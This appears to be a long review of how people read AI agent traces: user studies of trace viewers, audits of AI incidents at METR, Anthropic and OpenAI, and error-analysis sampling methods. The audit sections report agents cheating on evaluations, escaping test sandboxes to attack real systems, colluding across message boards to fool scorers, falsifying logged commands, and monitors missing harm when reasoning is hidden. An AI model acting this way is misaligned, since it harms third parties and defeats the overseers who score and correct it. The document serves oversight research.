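**VibeTrace.** Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions online. Each question was about part of a different real coding session and asked what the agent did, where an error was or what caused it. Participants saw five traces in VibeTrace and five in OpenCode's terminal display, and the researchers varied which traces appeared in which display. Participants answered 95 per cent of questions correctly with VibeTrace and 76 per cent with the terminal display. They took 44.0 seconds per question with VibeTrace, compared with 99.7 with the terminal display. Both differences were statistically significant. The experiment tested only reading, so it doesn't show whether restarting from a chosen step helps.

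**AgentGUI.** Eight people each read one trace in AgentGUI and one in Hermes Dashboard, the standard viewer for an agent called Hermes. The traces came from runs of 19 to 40 minutes in which the agent trained an image classifier or improved a prompt for answering medical questions. Participants answered 14 or 15 questions about each trace. They took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard. Accuracy was 93 per cent with AgentGUI and 80 per cent with the dashboard, though Zhao and colleagues note that one score of 50 per cent with the dashboard contributed to this gap.

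Participants saved the most time on questions about the files the agent produced (74 seconds) and how it spent its time (59 seconds). On the latter, all eight participants were faster with AgentGUI (*p* = 0.008, the lowest value the test can give with eight people). This is unsurprising, since AgentGUI charts the time spent on each activity, while dashboard users have to compare timestamps.

**AgentStepper.** Twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates did three tasks. Half used AgentStepper, and the other half read the console output and log files in an ordinary code editor. In the comprehension task, they had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about an agent that added a feature to a personal finance program and then got stuck repeating the same edit. The median score was 67 per cent with AgentStepper and 64 per cent with the logs, which is a negligible difference for groups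 of six.

The other two tasks were to find a bug in the software around the model, with 12 minutes for each. One agent couldn't connect to the container in which it was meant to run tests. The other suggested fixes that the software never applied, although the tool reported success. In each task, three of five AgentStepper users found the bug, compared with one of six in the other group. (Hutter and Pradel left out one AgentStepper user who already knew these agents.)

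They suggest that the list of file changes helped readers notice the unapplied fixes, because they could see that nothing had changed after the tool reported success. This is the best example in these studies of a display that reveals a fault that the messages hide.

Hutter and Pradel call the difference statistically significant in both tasks, but the published counts don't support this. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a two-sided *p*-value of about 0.24 for each task. Pooling all 22 attempts gives about 0.07, even if each person's two attempts count as independent. The result is promising, but chance differences among a few readers could explain it.

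**ReTrace** displays a model's reasoning trace as blocks or as a timeline. Eighteen people, eleven of them from computer science and engineering, each read three traces, one in each ReTrace display and one as plain text. The model had been answering a maths question, a question about a historical text and a logic puzzle. Participants summarised the model's strategy, and two raters who didn't know which display each participant had used scored the summaries from 0 to 2. The median score was 1.5 with either ReTrace display and 1 with plain text. Participants also found the task easier with ReTrace, but they weren't significantly faster.

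ReTrace also didn't help participants judge whether the model's answer was right. They judged correctly in 17 of 18 cases with plain text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The questions were so easy to check that there was almost no room for improvement.

The table gives the result for each new viewer first and for the plainer display second.

| Study | Speed | Understanding | Errors found | Perceived effort |
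|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, VibeTrace, 20 people | 44.0 s against 99.7 s per question | 95% against 76% correct, including questions about errors | Not measured without prompting | Not compared |
| Zhao and colleagues, AgentGUI, 8 people | 90 s against 145 s per question | 93% against 80% correct | Not measured without prompting | Lower mental demand, effort and frustration |
| Hutter and Pradel, AgentStepper, 12 people | Not compared | 67% against 64% (medians) | 6 of 10 attempts against 2 of 12 | Frustration 2.4 against 5.4 out of 7 |
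| Felder and colleagues, ReTrace, 18 people | No significant difference | Summaries 1.5 against 1.0 out of 2 (medians) | Answers judged correctly: 17 (blocks) and 16 (timeline) against 17, out of 18 | Workload 12.5 (blocks) and 15 (timeline) against 20.5 (medians) |

### Why looking up a fact is easier than noticing a fault

The clearest gains are in speed and in answering set questions. With a set question, readers know what to look for. To answer "Which packages did the agent install?", they can go to the installation commands and stop once they have the list. To find an unknown fault, they have to decide what should have happened at each step and compare it with what did. They also can't be sure when to stop, because finding nothing could mean that the run was sound or that they missed something.

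The chance of finding a fault is roughly

*a* × *b* × *c*

where *a* is the probability that the reader looks at the right step, *b* the probability that they then ask the right question about it, and *c* the probability that they recognise the fault in the answer. A better layout mostly raises *a*. Suppose that it raises *a* from 50 to 90 per cent, that *b* is 30 per cent and that *c* is 85 per cent. The chance of finding the fault then rises from about 13 to 23 per cent. In an experiment that supplies the question, *b* is close to 1, so the same layout would raise the score from about 43 to 77 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how a viewer could do very well in an experiment and still leave most faults unnoticed in use.

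In the experiment on silent defects, many participants never ran a check that could expose the fault, which suggests that *b* is often the weak point.

AgentGUI's experiment gave participants the quiz questions and also told them where in each viewer to find the relevant information. Zhao and colleagues did this so that unfamiliarity with a viewer wouldn't distort the results. This is a fair way to compare layouts, but it removes most of the searching.

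Their traces also contained faults that a supervisor would want to catch. In one, the agent wrote the answers to the practice questions into the prompt it was supposed to improve, against its instructions. It scored 100 per cent on the practice questions and 42 per cent on the test. In another, the agent scored its classifier twice on a sealed test set. The first question to participants could have been whether they saw anything wrong, but no such measure is reported.

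AgentStepper's bug tasks come closer to real fault-finding. Participants knew that a bug had made the agent fail, but not what kind of bug or where, as is normal for a developer with a failed run. Someone reading a run that seems to have succeeded doesn't know whether there is a bug at all. The experiment also included no traces without bugs, so it couldn't measure how often people would report a bug that wasn't there.

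### Samples, baselines and novelty

Fifty-eight people took part in the four comparisons, and many were students or researchers. AgentStepper's groups had only six people each, and their skills varied widely. People who knew more about language models tended to score higher with either display, so swapping one or two people between groups could have changed the result. VibeTrace, AgentGUI and ReTrace avoided much of this problem by having each person use every display.

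The people who built each viewer also designed its test, which can bias the results without any dishonesty. For example, AgentGUI's five kinds of question closely match its own views of activity, time, files, terminal output and debugging. Its builders naturally thought readers would want to know these things, but someone who had built a different viewer might have asked about the reasons for a decision or about a step the agent skipped. ReTrace's blind scoring is a useful precaution, and AgentStepper's free-text answers would have benefited from it too.

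The experiments often compared the new viewer with a very plain display. ReTrace was compared with a scrolling page of unformatted reasoning, and AgentStepper with raw logs, although Hutter and Pradel mention commercial log viewers that offer search and filters. VibeTrace and AgentGUI were at least compared with displays that people use. Beating raw logs shows that some structure is better than none, but none of the four experiments shows whether a graph or a set of phases would improve on a well-formatted transcript, which a team that already has one needs to know.

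A viewer also changes many things at once. VibeTrace adds cards, icons, colours, branches and links to the conversation, so its experiment can't show which of them helped. AGDebugger's first trial used a better comparison. Six participants looked for errors in two failed runs, once with the full tool and once without restarting and the overview of sessions. Any difference would have come from those two features, though six people are too few to measure it well.

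Novelty could bias the results in either direction. Felder and colleagues saw several participants explore ReTrace before starting the questions, which may have hidden a gain in speed. New and attractive software can also get better ratings than it would after a month. None of the four comparisons measured whether people still read more quickly, or still opened the viewer, after weeks of ordinary work.

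### Labels written by a model

ReTrace and AgentStepper both use a model to write the text that people read first. A wrong label can send readers to the wrong place or make them think they needn't look. In Felder and colleagues' published example, the traced model repeats a calculation and gets the same result. ReTrace labels this "correction", although it defines a correction as fixing an assumption or a calculation. A reader who saw only the label would think the model had found and fixed a mistake.

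Wrong labels can also distort an experiment. Participants estimated what share of the reasoning was verification, and their typical error fell from 14.6 percentage points with plain text to 0.3 with ReTrace. But ReTrace displays that share, and the answer scored as correct seems to come from the same labels. A participant who read the plain text carefully and disagreed with the labels would therefore count as wrong.

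*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) gives a rare figure for how often a model labels failures correctly. In Joshi's system, a model classifies each failed coding run, and the system then adds a flow diagram, an explanation and suggested fixes. The model classified 26 of 32 failures correctly, and its mistakes were mostly in runs where several things had gone wrong. At that rate, readers would start with the wrong type of failure in nearly one failed run in five.

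Joshi also tested the system with 20 people. The ten technical participants identified the root cause with 89 per cent accuracy using his reports, 68 per cent using an explanation from a general chatbot and 42 per cent using the raw trace. These results deserve little weight, for two reasons. The reports state the root cause, so readers could repeat it. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, since its table lists one planning failure among the 32, while its discussion gives the share of planning failures as 43.8 per cent.

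The developers interviewed for VibeTrace had similar doubts about agents' summaries and preferred displays based on observable actions. VibeTrace takes its sequence of actions and its red marks from OpenCode's records, which makes them more dependable than a model's description. When a model does write the text, a viewer should at least keep the original one click away, as ReTrace and AgentStepper do. This helps readers who already doubt a summary, but someone who finds it convincing has little reason to click. An experiment could measure this danger by planting wrong summaries and counting how many readers notice, but none of these experiments did.

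### Display choices with support from more than one study

The best-supported choice is to divide a trace into distinct parts and let the reader move from an overview to the original text. VibeTrace, AgentGUI and ReTrace all do this, and people understood more with each of them than with the plainer display. TraceView's five users also gave high ratings to moving from overview to detail. This design also suits how people read. Eight experienced users who tried VibeTrace on longer tasks typically started from the conversation, used the overview to find the relevant part and opened the details there, rather than reading the trace from beginning to end.

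Displaying a quantity directly also helps when designers know that readers will want it. AgentGUI's chart of time and ReTrace's display of how much reasoning went into each phase both made questions about those quantities much easier to answer, though the ReTrace result depends on its labels being correct.

Two studies give some support for showing changes to files. AgentGUI's users found information about output files faster, and AgentStepper's list of changes probably helped people spot the unapplied fixes. The studies measured different things, so neither fully confirms the other. But file changes are easy to record, and a program can extract them without a model's judgement.

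AgentGUI, AgentStepper and ReTrace all report lower perceived effort. Less effort might lead developers to open traces more often, which would be valuable even if each reading found no more faults. But lower perceived effort isn't evidence of better checking, since a display can also put people at ease by giving them false confidence.

Graphs with arrows have had mixed results. VibeTrace uses one and did well. TraceView's users disagreed about whether its graph was readable, and Felder and colleagues dropped an arrow diagram after trying it with four experts, because crossing lines made dense traces harder to follow. A graph is probably useful when a run branches, as with parallel subagents or a restart, but adds little to a linear run.

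None of the comparisons isolates the effect of folding, red error marks, stepping or restarting. Restarting may be the most useful of these for developers who already suspect a step, because they can use it to test the suspicion. In the date-parser run, a developer would first have to notice the exclusion in step six, but could then go back, remove it and see within seconds whether the two tests now pass.

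## Audits and incidents: what later review of stored traces found

When a run seems normal, nobody has a reason to reopen its trace. In 2025 and 2026, however, several organisations went back to stored traces from tests of AI models and found conduct that was not apparent from the scores. Most of the accounts come from the companies that ran the tests, or from outsiders who depended on those companies for access.

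### One model with three scores

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its standard set of software tasks. Its usual measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR treated runs in which the model had cheated.

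METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. A scorer that checks only the final result would mark either run as a success.

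| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates range from about a day and a half of work to nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

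An invented example shows how the same runs can give such different results. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of similar length, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30 per cent and the time horizon is shorter than these tasks. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 per cent and the horizon is longer. If the evaluator discards the four cheating runs, the rate is 3/6, or 50 per cent, and the horizon is the length of these tasks.

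None of the three ways to handle a run with cheating is clearly right. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success measures how well the model gets pass marks. Discarding it is sound only if the tasks the model cheats on are typical, but a model may well cheat more on the tasks it finds hardest. In METR's case, discarding the attempts left no data for several informative long tasks.

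The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. If a model cheated on two of those five, its success rate on them would differ by 40 percentage points depending on whether the two counted as failures or successes.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Even the strict figure counts cheating attempts as successes if METR didn't detect them. METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

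By inspecting the runs, METR found a reason not to trust its score, which someone looking only at the pass rate would have missed. The inspection did not produce a better score.

### What a leaderboard's logs revealed

A score can hide problems other than cheating. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared agents across models, benchmarks and scaffolds (the software around a model that turns it into an agent). Its logs of 21,730 runs contain over 2.5 billion tokens of model calls.

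That comes to about 115,000 tokens per run. A person reading at ordinary speed would need about six hours for one run and about 65 years of full-time work for the whole collection. Much of the text probably repeats, but even a tenth of it would be far too much for a research team to read. Kapoor and colleagues therefore automated the analysis and left a large-scale study of all the results for later. They found three kinds of problem in the logs they analysed.

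Many agents took shortcuts. Some found the benchmark on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets, and looked up the correct answer. Their scores correctly counted these answers as right but didn't measure whether the agents could do the task.

Agents also often took actions that would be catastrophic in a real product, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card. A scorer that only checks whether the right booking exists would pass that run, but anyone who read the payment step would fail it.

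The logs also revealed a major bug in the researchers' own scaffold for TAU-Bench, one of the benchmarks. The scores therefore partly reflected the bug. The researchers found it only after paying for a large set of evaluations. Reading a few traces from a small trial run might have saved that money, though such a check could easily miss a bug that affects few runs.

These findings are good evidence that scores can mislead in different ways, and that an evaluator can find out which by reading the traces. They don't establish how often correcting every fault would change a leaderboard's ranking. A later paper, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), makes the stronger claim in its title and cites a scoring bug that METR reported in HCAST, its own set of tasks. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) sets out a procedure for doing the analysis.

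### Anthropic's search for runs that reached the internet

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and accessed systems at Hugging Face. Anthropic then checked whether its own models had done anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff began reviewing traces on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and had identified three incidents by 24 July. In each one, Claude had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

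The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a secret piece of text on another machine. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests had noticed. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed either.

The three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic later had to extend the search twice:

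| Search | What prompted it | Traces covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's disclosure | 141,006 | Three incidents, the earliest from April |
| August | Staff noticed a missed set of traces while gathering material for METR | The missed set | A fourth incident, from January |
| After the fourth incident | Concern that there were more | About 481 million | The same four incidents, and no others as severe |

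In July, Anthropic wrote that it had reviewed 141,006 runs. In a fuller assessment in September, it explained that this review relied on an "agentic search", which presumably means an agent chose what to look at. Staff had used this method because there were so many traces and they wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. So "reviewed" can mean anything from a careful reading to a search that never opens the relevant file, and an outsider can't tell which happened from a large count.

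The fourth incident also came to light partly by luck. Anthropic had agreed to an outside audit, and it found the missing traces before the audit began because it had to collect its records for the auditor.

The first stage of the widest scan searched about 481 million traces from evaluations, training and other internal work for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. It flagged 9.2 million, or just under 2 per cent, which Claude reviewed in the second stage. Anthropic already knew about all four incidents and used the scan to look for more, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives the impression that the scan uncovered those four.

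The scan found the four known incidents again, which is a useful but weak check. A scan that misses half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time, and the people who designed this one already knew what the four looked like. A search for internet access would also miss faults that leave no sign of it, such as an agent excluding a failing test file and reporting success.

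Some of these runs would have looked like ordinary failures in a table of results. The run in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry ended when the session timed out. The January run ended when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 used up its tokens. That model had accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abort, but the command didn't work because of another misconfiguration. It tried to give up seven more times. The score would show only that the model hadn't found the flag, but a reader who opened the trace could have learned that the test was broken and that the agent had no way to stop.

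### How a second reading changed the account

Even after the right traces were found, it was still unclear what had happened in them. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend), because Claude seemed to believe the systems it attacked were part of a simulation. Claude repeatedly wrote this in its reasoning.

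By September, Anthropic had changed its position. It wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about the model's beliefs when its only evidence was the model's own statements. It now attributed the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

A comparison supports the new account. Anthropic showed the tool results from the Mythos 5 run to separate copies of the same model, one at a time and without the earlier conversation. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly treated about 1 per cent that way in its reasoning. The model could evidently recognise the signs, but it seldom did so during its task. This doesn't prove that the original reasoning was dishonest, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew it was misleading anyone.

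Another encouraging detail from July was that an internal research model had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. Anthropic had cautiously suggested that newer models might respond better, but when it later reran the model many times from the same point, the model backed off in only about 5 per cent of the reruns. A trace shows what an agent did once, so even a careful reader can't tell from it whether the agent would do the same again.

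The investigators mainly read the actions and reasoning in the traces, which came from runs of 10 to 34 hours of active work. The Claude Opus 4.7 incident comprised four runs, and they concentrated on the most aggressive one. They used models to classify the large volume of output from the reruns and follow-up questions. They designed the classifiers and read flagged outputs but couldn't check every result by hand, so Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than the absolute rates.

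One of Anthropic's automated offline monitors, which check traces after the fact, made much the same mistake as the July reading when Anthropic tested it on the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 1 per cent of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

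The same monitor flagged the internal research model only because the model's reasoning described the harm. The tool calls and results alone didn't trigger a flag, so hiding the reasoning from monitors can make them miss harm. One sensible response would be to scan each trace with and without the reasoning and have a person read the traces where the results differ. Anthropic hasn't reported testing this.

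### Investigating 1,200 agents at OpenAI

Anthropic had to find a handful of runs among millions. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, knew roughly which runs mattered but had far more of them than they could read. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

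The agents had been attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they cooperated mainly to look for a way to fool the scorer.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the "flags" that count as proof of success. They didn't use them because they thought the scorer would also read their traces and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check. An agent could have submitted the flag and passed, and no one could have told from the score alone how it got the flag.

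The investigators built up their evidence in several steps:

1. OpenAI first gave them about 285 traces, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion.
2. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym trace from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the address of the main message board. This produced 1,196 traces, some of which they already had, and brought the total to about 1,300.
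3. They also received 1.2 million entries from the board and reassembled them into more than 70,000 messages and files.
4. They matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them, so that they could follow a piece of work from one trace to another.
5. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board.
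6. They set agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the material and pick out passages for people to read.

The random check in step five is the part most worth copying because it estimates how much a collection leaves out, which counting traces can't do. But it covers only the main board, and METR also found agents communicating elsewhere. Most of the traces were also missing some activity, partly because resets of the agents' working environments had erased it.

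Many traces ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied heavily on the analysis agents. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, which the investigators condensed into a report that Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts at 91 pages. OpenAI supplied free API credits worth about $400,000, or roughly $300 per trace.

METR acknowledges that this was unreliable. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of traces. Checking their work was hard because a message or a line of reasoning often made no sense without a lot of surrounding context. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in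 the time available.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private project and described the change as something harmless. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to look again, it suggested that the original account might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the change.

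The human investigators also misread a word in the messages. They first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project, and learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

The result depended on the definition used, as it did in METR's scoring of GPT-5.6 Sol. One classifier flagged at least 20 per cent of the agents as having shown a clear interest in tampering with their traces. Looser criteria, which included some other ways of interfering with the scorer, gave about 50 per cent. Readers need the definition and a few examples to interpret either number.

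### Falsified records

In at least 96 of the traces, about 7 per cent, agents had tampered with the record so that it showed one command while something else happened. A logged command therefore wasn't always reliable evidence of what had run. In one trace, the logged command should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST" and the command finished at once.

In a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) stresses that all the falsified outputs the investigators saw were easily noticed tests like this one. The agents' preparations also remained visible in the traces. The scan used to count the cases missed some, including one by the agent that had started the message board, so 96 is a minimum. METR also can't rule out subtler falsifications.

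As far as METR could tell, the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, not human readers. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agent that expects its trace to affect its score has a reason to alter the trace, whoever reads it. Teams that score agents on their traces should therefore keep some records that the agent can't access and compare the traces against them.

### Limits on the investigation's independence

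OpenAI set the dates and agreed the seven questions for the investigators to answer. The investigators couldn't examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, or what happened after 13 July, when agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems. They also had no access to the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the text.

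In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, several commenters objected to the narrow scope and to OpenAI's control over access. Others pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol analysed the traces even though about 5 per cent of the agents ran on it. If the model tended to protect other agents, this method would fail when it mattered most. METR raises the same worry. It noticed no lies in the analysis but isn't confident that it would have caught them.

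Someone writing as one of the investigators added that they had mostly read the reasoning at points where agents made large advances, and hadn't looked into how runs ended. That is a natural way to reconstruct an attack, but it makes the excerpts a poor guide to what the agents were like most of the time.

### Whether routine reading would have caught the faults earlier

The faults at Anthropic lay in stored traces for about three months in the case of the April incidents and about seven months in the case of the January one. During that period, the company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of traces afterwards. It had already conceded in July that it and its partner could have reviewed the traces or network logs more thoroughly.

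Some of the evidence was in plain English. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and Opus 4.7 wrote that it had found a real website. Anyone who read those lines would probably have alerted someone.

The hard part was finding the incidents in the traces. Opus 4.7 spent more than 1,800 actions on its proper target before it found the real company, so a reader who stopped halfway through would have seen nothing wrong. So few runs were bad that someone reading a small random sample would almost certainly have missed them all. Before July, a reader also wouldn't have known that the connection was open. Anthropic's staff found the incidents within two days of starting, but they already knew exactly what to look for.

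Tests of monitors on the old traces have the same weakness. Anthropic reports that its new real-time monitors reliably catch this behaviour, but it built them after the incidents. Its cybersecurity classifiers would also have blocked the three main incidents, but they react to the instructions for the exercise. They flag so much in hacking tests that Anthropic doesn't use them there, and flags on nearly every run wouldn't have helped anyone find these incidents.

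OpenAI's experience is also a reason not to judge a monitoring system by what it has found. In June, METR noted that OpenAI had detected and shared several cases of misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol, and took this as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would detect worse tendencies. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. The investigation excluded safeguards, so it can't show whether nobody noticed the boards or someone noticed and failed to act.

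Since July, Anthropic has mainly added automated checks. A classifier now monitors evaluations for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Offline monitoring covers most other internal use of its most advanced agents. Partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must continuously monitor the models' reasoning, actions and network traffic, and report any breach of the test's limits to a person. Under these measures, staff read traces in response to alerts and are not required to read ordinary traces more often.

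Such a system depends on what people do with the alarms. Anthropic's automated monitors had flagged faulty training environments that rewarded cheating or contained broken tasks. By spring 2026, the flags were arriving faster than staff could deal with them, and reviewers dismissed some valid ones as false positives, which left the faulty environments in use for longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

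## Practitioners' routines: which traces to read, and how many

A team that opens traces only when an alarm goes off will find only the kinds of fault it has alarms for. To find other kinds, someone has to read unflagged traces, and there are usually far more of these than anyone can read. The best-known routine for this is error analysis, in which a person reads a sample of traces, notes the failures in free text, then groups and counts them.

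Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar have taught error analysis to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers. In *AI Evals*, their collected answers to students' questions, they warn that the answers are "sharp opinions about what works in most cases". They base their advice on their own projects and teaching rather than on experiments, and they sell a course on the subject. A few studies test parts of the advice, though most weren't designed to.

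### Error analysis step by step

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, set out the procedure, which they last revised in September 2026. It goes roughly like this:

1. Collect about 100 varied traces. A team with no users yet can run the agent on invented requests.
2. Read at least 30 of them without a model's suggestions, and write a note on the first thing that goes wrong in each.
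3. Sort the notes into groups of similar failures and count each group. A model can propose the groups, but a person should revise them.
4. Let an agent search the remaining traces for more failures like these, and accept or reject each suggestion.
5. Continue until new traces reveal no new kind of failure and don't change the existing groups.

A note on the date-parser run might read: "Left out the test file that had failed, never ran it again, said all tests pass." The note describes what happened without guessing why. Husain and Shankar postpone the search for causes until the team has decided which failures to fix, partly so the reader can get through more traces.

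They also advise against writing a detailed checklist before reading, since readers tend to overlook whatever isn't on it. People often learn what they want from an agent only by watching it work. A support agent may follow company policy by passing every refund to a human, and the team may not realise how frustrating this is until someone reads a few conversations.

Langfuse's *Error Analysis for LLM Applications* applies much the same method to a chatbot that helps a parent with phone problems and speaks as if it were the parent's child. Langfuse makes software for storing and reviewing traces, so it too has a stake in the method. Its notes are short, such as "Too long" or a remark that the chatbot mentioned an icon that didn't exist. A model then grouped the notes, and it put failing to disclose that the parent was talking to a support agent in the same group as actively posing as the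 child. A person separated the two failures because they needed different changes to the instructions.

In Langfuse's counts, the chatbot posed as the child in 11 of the 19 traces labelled at that point, or 58 per cent. A sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 34 to 80 per cent, so a chart of these counts can easily look more precise than it is. Langfuse calls the figures illustrative and advises labelling all 100 traces before setting priorities.

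Noting only the first failure in each trace saves time, because later failures often follow from it, but the counts then understate failures that tend to come late in a run. In the Anthropic incident, the model reached a real company only late in the run, so a reader who noted a small slip at action 40 and moved on to the next trace would have missed the attack. When an agent can do serious harm, the reader should at least look through the rest of the run for actions that can't be undone.

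### When to stop

Langfuse suggests reading traces until 20 in a row show no new category of failure, which typically happens after about 100 traces in total. Twenty traces are weak evidence by themselves, because a failure that affects 5 per cent of runs would not appear in 20 random traces about 36 per cent of the time.

A better guide is the number of failure types that have appeared exactly once. Dividing it by the number of traces read gives the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next trace will show a new type. If four types have appeared exactly once in 100 random traces, that chance is about 4 per cent. The estimate needs a random sample with one label per trace, and the first-failure rule supplies that label.

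*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) offers a partial check of the stopping rule. The researchers built their first list of failure types from 50 random traces of one coding agent, and needed no new category after 150 cases. So a list of common failures can stop growing within a couple of hundred traces, at least for agents that all do the same kind of work. The study doesn't show that 100 is enough for a product with many different uses, or that the method finds more faults than another method would in the same time.

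### The chance of seeing a rare failure

If a failure affects a share *p* of runs, the chance that at least one of *n* random traces contains it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of runs affected | 30 traces | 50 traces | 100 traces | Traces needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 99% | Over 99% | 29 |
| 5% | 79% | 92% | 99% | 59 |
| 1% | 26% | 39% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 2,995 |

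The last column is close to 3 ÷ *p*. By the same rule, a team that reads 100 random traces and never sees a certain failure can be fairly confident only that the failure affects fewer than about 3 per cent of runs.

These figures assume that a reader notices every failure in the traces they open, which the experiments on checking answers do not support. If the reader notices only half of the failures, *p* is effectively halved. Reading 50 traces then gives a 22 per cent chance of finding a failure that occurs in 1 per cent of traces, and a 95 per cent chance requires reading 598.

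Reading traces at random is a poor way to find very rare failures. In Anthropic's first search, six of the 141,006 runs were affected. A random sample of 1,000 would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of including any of them, and staff would have had to read about 55,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance.

Routine reading can therefore find failures that affect a few per cent of runs, and sometimes rarer ones if it continues for long enough. Its great advantage is that nobody has to predict the failure. Finding a failure that affects one run in ten thousand requires a scan, and someone has to describe what the scan should look for. Reading and scanning are both likely to miss failures that are very rare and unforeseen, unless they cause a complaint or make the run unusual in some measurable way.

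### Random, weighted and model-chosen samples

Readers can improve their odds of finding failures by choosing traces that show signs of a problem. *AI Evals* lists ways to do this, including picking extreme values such as a very long delay, following up negative feedback, and asking a model to flag likely failures. But extreme values may have nothing to do with quality, users don't report every problem, and a model tends to flag the kinds of problems it can already detect.

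Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026) ran the best test of such choices in *Signals*. They drew three samples of 100 stored traces from a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline and shop customers. One sample was random. Another contained only conversations with at least ten user messages. For the third, a program looked for signs of trouble, such as a user correcting the agent, near-identical replies, failed tool calls and repeated actions. It also looked for thanks and other signs of success, because good runs can be instructive. The program used fixed rules and no model, so it took little compute to run.

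Three experts then read all 300 traces without knowing which sample each came from. They judged whether each trace contained enough evidence for a developer to form at least one plausible idea for improving the agent.

| Sample | All traces informative | Failed runs informative | Successful runs informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 76% | 41% |
| Long conversations | 74% | 84% | 50% |
| Chosen by signals | 82% | 96% | 67% |

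Choosing traces by length and choosing them by signals both beat random sampling, but the difference between the two methods could easily be chance (*p* = 0.23). A team without a program to detect the signals can therefore get much of the benefit by reading its longest traces. Part of that benefit comes from picking more failures: 70 per cent of the long conversations had failed, against 37 per cent of the random sample. When the researchers adjusted for this, the long conversations scored 63 per cent and those chosen by signals scored 78 per cent.

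The last column shows that even when runs were picked at random, two in five of the successful ones gave a developer something to work on, such as a broken policy or wasteful use of tools. A team that reads only failed runs would miss these problems.
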